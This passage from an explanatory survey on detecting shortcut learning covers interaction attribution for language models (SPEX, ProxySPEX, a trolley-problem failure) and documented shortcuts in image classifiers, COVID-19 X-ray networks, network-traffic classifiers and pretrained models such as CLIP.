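*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made the search practical for about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few combinations have much influence. Its method, the Spectral Explainer, explains a single answer from a large language model. It replaces some words with a placeholder for an unknown word, runs the model and records a score, such as the log-probability of the original answer.

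A Fourier transform rewrites this score as a sum over sets of words,

f(mask) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of words in S that the mask keeps).

Each of the 2ⁿ sets S has one coefficient, F(S). In the models with two cues, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the pair effect, which gives 0.25 for the product, −0.25 for the capped sum and −0.5 for the exclusive-or. With more words, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average pair effect over every way of masking the other words. Once SPEX has the large coefficients, it can convert them into Shapley values or interaction indices without running the model again.

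To find those coefficients, SPEX gives each word a random code of b bits. With b = 8, there are 256 ways to select bit positions from the code, and each selection defines a mask that keeps the words with an odd number of ones in those positions. A short calculation on the model's outputs for the 256 masks groups all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total in each. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

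The total gives the size of that coefficient but doesn't show which set of words it belongs to. SPEX therefore repeats the 256 runs after switching certain words, so that masks that kept them now remove them and vice versa. The total changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in the set. If only single words mattered, ten well-chosen switches would identify one word among 1,000, because each would reveal one binary digit of the word's position.

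For sets of several words, SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose the switches. The basic decoder succeeds if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, which allows one wrong sign for a set of four words, and used a refined decoder that can sometimes tolerate more. After decoding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the bins, which can expose others, and repeats the process. It uses C = 3 different assignments of codes because two large coefficients that share a bin under one assignment will usually be in different bins under another.

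The number of model runs is about

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n.

For 1,000 words, this is roughly 38,000 runs. SPEX actually uses 43,008, because error-correcting codes come in fixed sizes and it also needs the runs without switches. Testing each set of four words once would take almost a million times as many runs.

Kang and colleagues tested the result by using it to predict the model's output under random masks. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. On film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX scored 0.71 with only 82 nonzero coefficients on average, while LIME scored 0.59. On passages of 256 to 511 words from a reading test that requires arithmetic, SPEX scored 0.48 and LIME 0.43. More than half of the variation there remained unexplained, so a developer should check R² before trusting the list of interactions.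 Random masks remove about half of the words, so even a high R² mostly reflects accuracy on text with that much missing.

### The altered trolley problem

The *SPEX* paper also used the method to investigate a wrong answer. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the trolley was heading away from the people and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. They then asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The correct answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

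According to Shapley values, the two occurrences of "trolley" had the most influence towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are central to the familiar version of the trolley problem, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. If so, the model used the wording as a shortcut to a memorised answer and took too little account of the trolley's direction.

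*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a later post by Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), describes a test of this explanation. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect on the answer, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than the interaction score because the test uses ordinary sentences instead of sentences full of placeholders. It also shows how attribution could have misled a developer into changing only "trolley". Showing that the whole set matters would also require replacing three of the four words at a time, and replacing four unrelated words, but the post doesn't report those results.

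This is a single example, and changing the prompt avoids the error for one puzzle without repairing the model. The finding also didn't carry over to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. That model answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 trials, but SPEX found different interactions, including a three-way interaction among the words "you haven't yet" and a negative one between "trolley" and the opening "A". Deleting the final sentence, about not having stretched, raised accuracy to 20.8%, although that sentence gives a reason for the correct answer.

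### Successors to SPEX

Later methods mainly reduce the number of model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, observed that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets within it usually do too. In their examples from two tasks, over 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word from an influential set were also influential. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, because such trees are good at building larger combinations from smaller ones. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees. This takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, which needs about 20,000 for a 100-word text.

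The exclusive-or breaks this pattern, because the pair has a large coefficient while both single cues have coefficients of 0. Simulations in *ProxySPEX* confirm that the trees do worse when large sets lack influential subsets. ProxySPEX is therefore least suited to the kind of fault that does not show up in Shapley values at all.

ProxySPEX can also treat training images as features, by measuring how a prediction changes when the network trains on different subsets of them. Influence functions score training images one at a time, so they can understate the importance of near-duplicates, because removing just one has little effect. In an example from Butler and colleagues' post, the classification of a horse image depended heavily on a cluster of dog images with similar outlines. Finding such a cluster could help a developer identify a shortcut, but each subset tested requires training another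 network.

Butler and colleagues came closest to repairing a model. They used interactions to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama 3.1 8B, and report that this could improve accuracy on questions about US history. Attention heads are components that combine information from different parts of a text. The heads were selected for their effect on accuracy, and the study did not try to remove a known shortcut.

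In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduce ProxySHAP, which calculates interactions from the trees much faster and adds an optional correction for what the trees missed. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and worked with more than 1,000 features. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model runs far exceeds n^(k − 1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest set. For sets of four among 1,000 words, that means far more than a billion runs, so a developer has to rely on the trees alone.

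Some failures of language models can be explained without interactions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined wrong answers on four realistic benchmarks by attributing the model's preference for an incorrect word over the correct one. On three of the benchmarks, a heatmap of the prompt was enough to reveal the problem in most cases. One recurring pattern was that the model put too little weight on relevant words. Attributions take less computation than interactions, so it makes sense to start with them and turn to interactions when the heatmap is uninformative or when editing the highlighted words changes nothing, as with "trolley".

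### Reading the results

A faithful list of interactions can still be too long to use. In the *ProxySPEX* experiments on film reviews and image captions, an explanation needed about 200 coefficients to stay accurate, each for a set of words or image patches in a single input. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. *FINCH* (2025) offers a way to draw higher-order interactions, which ordinary plots of Shapley values leave out. Janizek and colleagues found that even many pairwise interactions in film reviews made little intuitive sense, and they could not tell whether the training data were too limited or the model had learned larger combinations that pairs can't express.

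A long list also makes it easy to cherry-pick plausible entries. The four words from GPT-4o mini are highly plausible because they resemble a summary of the trolley problem, while "you haven't yet" from Llama is implausible. The same method produced both, and the difference in plausibility is no reason to think that one is more faithful than the other. The synonym test supports the explanation for GPT-4o mini. For Llama, deleting the last sentence removed the three odd words along with twelve others, so the improvement can't be attributed to that interaction.

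## Shortcuts found in trained image classifiers

Researchers have also found unplanted shortcuts in classifiers trained on ordinary data. The cases differ in what first made researchers suspect a shortcut and in how well later tests confirmed it.

### The copyright tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One was a neural network already trained on a larger image collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics from small patches of an image and trains a linear classifier on them. It isn't a neural network, but LRP can explain its predictions too. The two models ranked horse photographs above the others about equally well. Their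 average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. A search of the dataset then turned up similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online archive. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

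Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag's effect by editing photographs. When they removed it from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier missed the horse, while the network's score barely changed. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". They edited only a few photographs, but across the test set the classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. It similarly relied on water to recognise boats, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

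According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on show-jumping hurdles to recognise horses. Accuracies alone could have wrongly suggested that the network did too, because both models recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles. The network responded to the rider's knees and to the horse itself, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Hurdles and this pose tend to occur together, which may explain why the network was more accurate on those photographs. Erasing the hurdles would test this interpretation directly.

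### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. So they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the heatmap-clustering method that later failed on several of Delzer and Bender's datasets.

The developer computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a class. The software then shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell. This gives all the heatmaps the same shape and makes them faster to compare. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

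Next, the software links each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. A matrix W records the links, with wᵢⱼ = 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't. A second matrix, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference between them is the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W.

To see why this matrix is useful, give each heatmap i a number vᵢ. Multiplying L by the list of these numbers gives

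(Lv)ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ),

which adds up the differences between a heatmap's number and those of its neighbours. If all the heatmaps in a linked group have the same number, every difference is zero. Each separate group therefore gives L one eigenvalue of zero, and the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups. In real data, a few links usually connect the groups, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The developer then looks for an eigengap, a sudden jump in the sorted list of eigenvalues, and takes the number of eigenvalues before the jump as the number of groups. In practice, the software uses a rescaled version of L that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

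A standard clustering algorithm assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person then looks at examples. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, this produced four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps produced only one group, so it would not have revealed the tag.

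A developer can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all twenty classes by how clearly the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps separated into groups, "horse" came first and "boat" second. Neither class had stood out when they compared the two models' scores.

Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with a simpler case, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two groups, one for images that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. The result is less clear when a cue's position varies, because the software compares heatmaps cell by cell. The horse tag was split between two groups only because the photographs had different formats, and a cue that appeared anywhere in the image could be split among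 many more.

### A shortcut in the padding of aeroplane photographs

The horse tag is weak evidence that SpRAy can find unsuspected shortcuts, since SpRAy's inventors already knew about the tag. The neural network in the same study provides better evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected its heatmaps by hand for all twenty classes and found no similar shortcut. SpRAy then separated out a small group of aeroplane images whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

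The cause was how they had prepared the images. The network accepts only square images, so they had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. Aeroplane photographs often have clear sky at the top and bottom, so the filling usually formed smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

They tested this by making the images square in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. On photographs without an aeroplane, adding plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. Bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides, as expected if the network had learned about sky.

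The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this shortcut was milder than the one based on the tag. But nobody had suspected it, even though experts had already examined the network's heatmaps. The network might raise false alarms when a camera is pointed at an empty sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested changing the training data and the padding, but left this to future versions of the model.

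Later work has made the approach practical for larger image collections. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extended SpRAy to such collections. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) groups images by the network's internal features instead of by heatmap. It uses Grad-CAM to give more weight to features from important regions, so that two images fall into the same group if the network used similar content in them, even in different places. The software then draws a summary picture for each group, but the user still has to recognise and mark the groups that appear to depend on a spurious correlation.

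### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what such networks learn. They could not simply test the originals because many groups had published training instructions but not the trained models. Training also involves randomness, so the same instructions can produce different networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which covers the 2021 journal version of the study, the audit eventually included hundreds of models.

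The main problem was that the positive and negative images came from different sources. The first of two datasets copied the design of the published studies. Its positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which volunteers had collected from scientific articles and websites. Its negative images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

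DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Two of the four groups are empty, because there are no positive images from the hospital and no negative images from the article repository. The developer therefore can't compute the accuracies that would expose the shortcut, and more images from the same sources wouldn't help. Training the network to ignore the source, a common remedy for milder cases, doesn't work either, because the source perfectly predicts the diagnosis in these data.

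*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had earlier shown how much a network could gain by recognising the hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers usually score such networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's network, trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both. A model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital reached 0.861. At a third institution, the network's AUC fell to 0.815.

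When DeGrave and colleagues tested the COVID-19 networks on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers had expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better on outside images, because the positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team. But these networks also lost much of their performance on outside images. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, at different times, which left enough differences for a network to use to tell the two groups apart.

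A drop in performance at another hospital can have causes other than shortcuts, and the study checked several. Simpler models, which some researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts, lost as much performance. So did models trained to detect only COVID-19 instead of several diseases at once. The task itself might also have changed, because images in scientific articles tend to show obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in the laboratory but may have had no visible signs. However, performance still dropped when only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 were counted. Shortcuts were therefore the best remaining explanation, but these tests did not show which shortcuts the models had learned.

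### Markers, image edges and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues by drawing heatmaps with Expected Gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-negative training images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease would appear, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols that show which side of the patient is which. These markers had a different style in each source. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows drawn on images for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. In one COVID-positive image, the strongest attributions were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

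They then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. Their method, CycleGAN, uses a generator G for one direction and a generator F for the other. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. A generator could succeed by drawing a completely different patient, so the training also penalises

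‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁ + ‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁,

where X is a negative image and Y a positive one. This is the total difference between each original image and the result of converting it to the other class and back. It is small only if the generators preserve most of the patient's X-ray, so the changes they do make indicate what distinguishes the two classes.

The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, which is consistent with real COVID-19, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes reflect differences in the data, and a classifier might use only some of them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This confirms that the classifiers used something the generators had changed, but because the lungs and markers changed together, the test doesn't show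 which mattered.

To isolate the effect of the laterality markers, the researchers manually swapped only the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280.

Pasting anything into an X-ray creates unnatural edges, which could themselves affect the prediction. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. This result from one pair of images shows that a marker can outweigh everything else in an X-ray, but not how often this happens.

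The heatmaps also led to a cue that few people would otherwise have thought to test, the position of the patient's shoulders. The shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did.

### Shortcuts that also work at other hospitals

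The drop in performance on outside images revealed shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts would not cause such a drop. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that recognised a patient's sex would do better than chance on both without detecting any disease.

To see whether this was possible, they trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the projection of the X-ray, meaning whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The networks' predictions of both generalized well to other hospitals. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets, and the earlier edit had shown that their COVID-19 classifier was sensitive to it.

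They conclude from this that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the other half probably came from shortcuts that still worked there. The conclusion follows if any of the remaining half came from such shortcuts, but the study did not measure how much did. Measuring this would require testing on patients matched for sex, projection and position.

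A shortcut of this kind may mislead doctors even though it still improves predictions at the second hospital. In Allen School (2021), the university department's account of the study, DeGrave explains that a doctor expects a positive result to reflect something in the lungs, and will often already have taken the patient's age or sex into account. If the network has used the same information without the doctor knowing, the doctor may count it twice.

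These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

The researchers did not repair the networks, and the data gave them little means of doing so. They recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify likely confounders in advance. Janizek also cautioned against checking only a few X-rays.

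### Sharpness and contrast, which have no location

A heatmap can highlight a marker on an X-ray because the marker occupies a particular part of the image, but sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image. They vary between hospitals with equipment, software and technique. If a network uses overall sharpness to recognise an X-ray's source, a heatmap will spread that influence across the pixels, including some over the lungs. A radiologist could easily mistake this for evidence that the network is using signs of disease.

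Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched for these cues with neural networks, each trained to detect one cue. They started with 46,894 X-rays of patients with no abnormal findings and divided them at random into two equal classes. They changed the sharpness of every image in one class and trained a network to tell the classes apart. Since the X-rays showed no disease, the network could only succeed by detecting sharpness. They trained a second detector for contrast in the same way.

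Each detector had to pass two tests. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, so sharpness and contrast should not differ between the classes, and a detector should have an AUC near 0.5. The detectors used in the main analysis had AUCs of 0.56 for sharpness and 0.48 for contrast. For the second test, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class in these data, and the detectors separated the classes perfectly.

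They then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays that computer scientists had assembled. A detector with no information about COVID-19 could separate positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness, or 0.81 using contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

To see what this meant for a diagnostic network, Zhang and colleagues trained one on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

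| Training data | AUC on new images from the same collection | AUC on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A developer who compared only the scores in the middle column would choose the COVIDx network, which is barely better than chance anywhere else. An AUC of 0.78 may be close to the best possible for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and a perfect score should have raised suspicion.

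The detectors examine only the data, so they show that a cue was available, not that the diagnostic network used it. COVIDx probably has other differences between its sources too, including the kinds of marker that DeGrave and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether changing the sharpness of test images changed the COVIDx network's predictions, as the marker swap did for markers. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop came from sharpness and contrast.

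The contrast detector separated real X-rays from realistic synthetic ones almost perfectly, so adding synthetic images to only one class would introduce a new shortcut. Developers can use the detectors before training a model, but someone must first suspect a cue and build a detector for it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a broader approach, free software that computes statistics for an entire collection of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review before training begins.

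### How many shortcuts the cases leave out

The evidence that these shortcuts existed is strong where researchers edited a cue and compared the result with a suitable control, as DeGrave and colleagues did. The drop in performance on images from other sources is evidence that the shortcuts mattered. Published cases, including well-known ones such as the coloured patches beside skin lesions, can't give a success rate for heatmaps because they leave out most misses and the searches that found nothing.

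People can miss shortcuts when they inspect heatmaps. Experts looked through the heatmaps for twenty classes without noticing the padding in the aeroplane images. In COVIDx, sharpness and contrast differed strongly between the classes, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to rely on heatmaps to find this.

False alarms are another problem that case reports rarely mention. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested heatmaps as a routine warning system. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and applied them there and at three other hospitals (Stanford Hospital and two in Hanoi). Each network made 303,768 decisions, and for each decision the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the relevant anatomy. Between 47% and 66% of the warnings were for correct decisions.

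These cases are false alarms when the goal is to catch wrong diagnoses, but some may still reveal shortcuts, because a correct diagnosis with a heatmap centred on a marker can be a sign that the model relied on the marker. Telling shortcuts apart from faulty heatmaps would require editing the images, which is hard to do for hundreds of thousands of decisions.

### Network traffic, where developers can list every cue

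The search for shortcuts can be more systematic in classifiers of computer network traffic. Some are trained to identify which application produced a stream of encrypted data, or whether the data came from malicious software. The content is unreadable, but each packet of data has a header whose named fields, such as the sender's address, provide a list of possible cues that photographs lack.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, used this list to find shortcuts without any explanations of a model. For each field X, they calculated how much it reveals about the label Y. The basic measure is the mutual information

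I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log[ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ],

which is zero if the field and the label are independent. A field with a different value in every packet would seem to predict the label perfectly in any dataset, simply because no value ever repeats. The researchers therefore subtracted the amount expected by chance and rescaled the result so that 1 is the maximum.

They ranked the fields by this score and used their knowledge of computer networks to judge which of the top ones were spurious. Addresses and port numbers ranked high in all three kinds of task. These fields identify particular machines and connections in a recording, and would differ in another office or month. The researchers then masked the suspicious fields and measured the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained neural network for this kind of data.

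| Dataset | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Sequence numbers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 91.6% | 85.7% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 25.5% | 41.4% |

Masking addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by anywhere from less than one point to more than thirteen. Masking sequence numbers, which keep packets in order, lowered accuracy by over ten points on SurfsharkVPN but slightly improved it on two other datasets. A fixed list of forbidden fields would therefore remove useful information from some datasets and leave shortcuts in others.

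Removing another field, the name of the website that a user is contacting, had less consistent effects. Wang and colleagues write that removing it reliably lowers accuracy, but in their results NetMamba sometimes did better without it. They also tested on traffic from the same recordings as the training data, so a loss of accuracy shows only that a field was useful in those recordings. The judgement that it would fail elsewhere is based on knowledge of how computer networks operate.

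A direct comparison of network conditions showed that the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, had a very different distribution on a fast, stable connection than on a slow, unreliable one, even for the same applications. Packet length hardly changed. A classifier that had learned typical window sizes on a good connection could therefore fail on a bad one.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) suggests why the loss was so large on ISCXVPN2016, a widely used benchmark. On average, 87% of the connection identifiers in the data occurred with only one application, and those connections contained about 78% of packets. A classifier could therefore label most of the traffic by memorising which identifier went with which application. This discovery also came from counting values in the data.

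Wang and colleagues argue that every shortcut must appear in a ranking like theirs, because a model can't exploit a field that is unrelated to the label. This is true of a field that the model uses alone, but not of combinations such as an exclusive-or, where each field may be unrelated to the label on its own. Such a shortcut could rank last, and finding it would require searching combinations of fields or explaining how fields interact in the trained model.

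## Shortcuts found in pretrained image and language models

The horse classifier and the COVID-19 networks each performed one task, so their shortcuts could cause errors only in that task. Developers now often start from a pretrained model, a network someone else has trained on a large, general collection of data. The network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. If the representation captures the text printed on X-rays better than the condition of the lungs, every diagnostic classifier built on it can end up relying on that text. Developers can repair each classifier separately, but they have to repeat the work for each new task, and they may have to wait for the pretrained model's owner to release a repaired version.

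In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the pretrained models themselves. They studied unsupervised models, which learn without labels for any particular task. Attribution methods usually explain a class score, but these models have no classes, so the researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar. Similarity matters because a classifier trained on the model's representation will tend to give similar images the same label.

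### How BiLRP explains similarity

The similarity of images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations,

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′),

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of x. LRP can divide each of these numbers among the pixels of its own image. If rᵢₖ is the share of pixel i in the first image and r′ⱼₖ the share of pixel j in the second, then, apart from any relevance that leaks to biases, Φₖ(x) = Σᵢ rᵢₖ and Φₖ(x′) = Σⱼ r′ⱼₖ. Substituting these sums gives

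y = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Σₖ rᵢₖ × r′ⱼₖ ].

The bracket is the BiLRP score for one pixel from each image, and the scores for all pairs add up to the similarity.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one that responds to printed text and one that responds to opacity in the lungs. The first X-ray has the values 3 and 1, and the second has 2 and 1. Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, of which 6 comes from the text and 1 from the opacities. Removing the text from either X-ray lowers the similarity to 1. The text matters only when both images have it, and a separate heatmap for each image would not show this. The 6 is also the pair effect of the two pieces of text, which is the similarity with both present, minus the similarity with each one alone, plus the similarity with neither (7 − 1 − 1 + 1).

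BiLRP can also work backwards one layer at a time, dividing the relevance of each pair of neurons among pairs in the layer below. Each lower pair receives a fraction equal to the product of two ordinary LRP fractions, one from each image. Software can therefore run LRP once per image for every number in the representation and multiply the results, as in the formula above. The explanation is still very large, because two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues combined pixels into patches and drew lines only between the pairs of patches that contributed most.

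### Text on X-rays and logos on trucks

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images from the internet to their captions. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 classifier from data like those used to train the faulty classifiers of 2020. They took 2,597 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 342 positive and 193 negative ones from a public GitHub repository.

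The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. It gave false alarms for 40% of the negative GitHub images, or about ten of only 25.

In the BiLRP explanations for pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. These annotations could explain the pattern of errors, because they would help a classifier separate GitHub images from NIH images but not sick patients from healthy ones within GitHub. The researchers could compute the explanations without knowing where the images came from. However, the example pairs do not show how much of the 40% the annotations caused. Measuring that would require editing the images, as in the marker swaps used to test the earlier COVID-19 networks.

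Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on CLIP and two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. BiLRP traced the similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner, whereas the other two models relied on the truck. They then inserted a logo into every test image, so that it no longer indicated the class. They also trained classifiers for sixteen kinds of fish and tested them on photographs that included people, after rebalancing the classes. They compared the unsupervised models with a supervised model that had the same architecture but learned from labels.

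| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

A developer choosing a model by its scores on the original truck images would pick CLIP, but CLIP did worse than the supervised model once every image had a logo. On the fish images, all three unsupervised models matched images by the people in them, and CLIP focused on faces. CLIP's accuracy on the images with people fell only slightly more than the supervised model's, so this shortcut did less harm than one would expect from the heatmap.

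One explanation is that these shortcuts come mainly from how the models learn and less from flaws in the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give two crops of the same photograph similar representations. A person in the centre tends to appear in both crops, so the model can match them by recognising the person. CLIP learns to match images to captions, and printed text and faces help with that. These mechanisms are plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data, so comparing it with the other models can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. Training one model in several ways on the same images would be a cleaner test.

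### A defect detector that relied on fine detail

Factories use anomaly detectors to find damaged products. Defects are rare and varied, so these detectors learn only from images of intact products and flag whatever differs from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which scores a new image by its squared distance to the training images, giving the most weight to the nearest. They selected five kinds of product on which it did well, including bottles and pills. Its average F1 score was 0.92, where F1 combines missed defects and false alarms and a perfect detector scores 1.

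Heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of cosine patterns vₖ, from broad gradients to fine grain. These patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so

‖x − u‖² = Σₖ [ vₖ · (x − u) ]².

The detector's output stays the same, but the explanation now divides the score among frequencies as well as pixels. The unexplained part of the score came mostly from high frequencies, which are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. This kind of explanation can also cover cues such as the sharpness of chest X-rays.

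That made the detector sensitive to how software shrinks the photographs. The original method kept some pixels and dropped the others, which leaves a lot of fine grain. Switching to a method that smooths the image as it shrinks it lowered the average F1 score to 0.80 and raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%. The new images were better, but they had lost the high frequencies that had pushed the anomaly scores above the threshold. A new threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but only if somebody noticed that the scores had shifted.

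Variations on the detector support this account. Squaring the differences gives a large local defect more weight than faint noise over the whole image. With absolute differences, which give the noise more weight, the F1 score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, which give the noise less weight, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

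### Repairing the pretrained model

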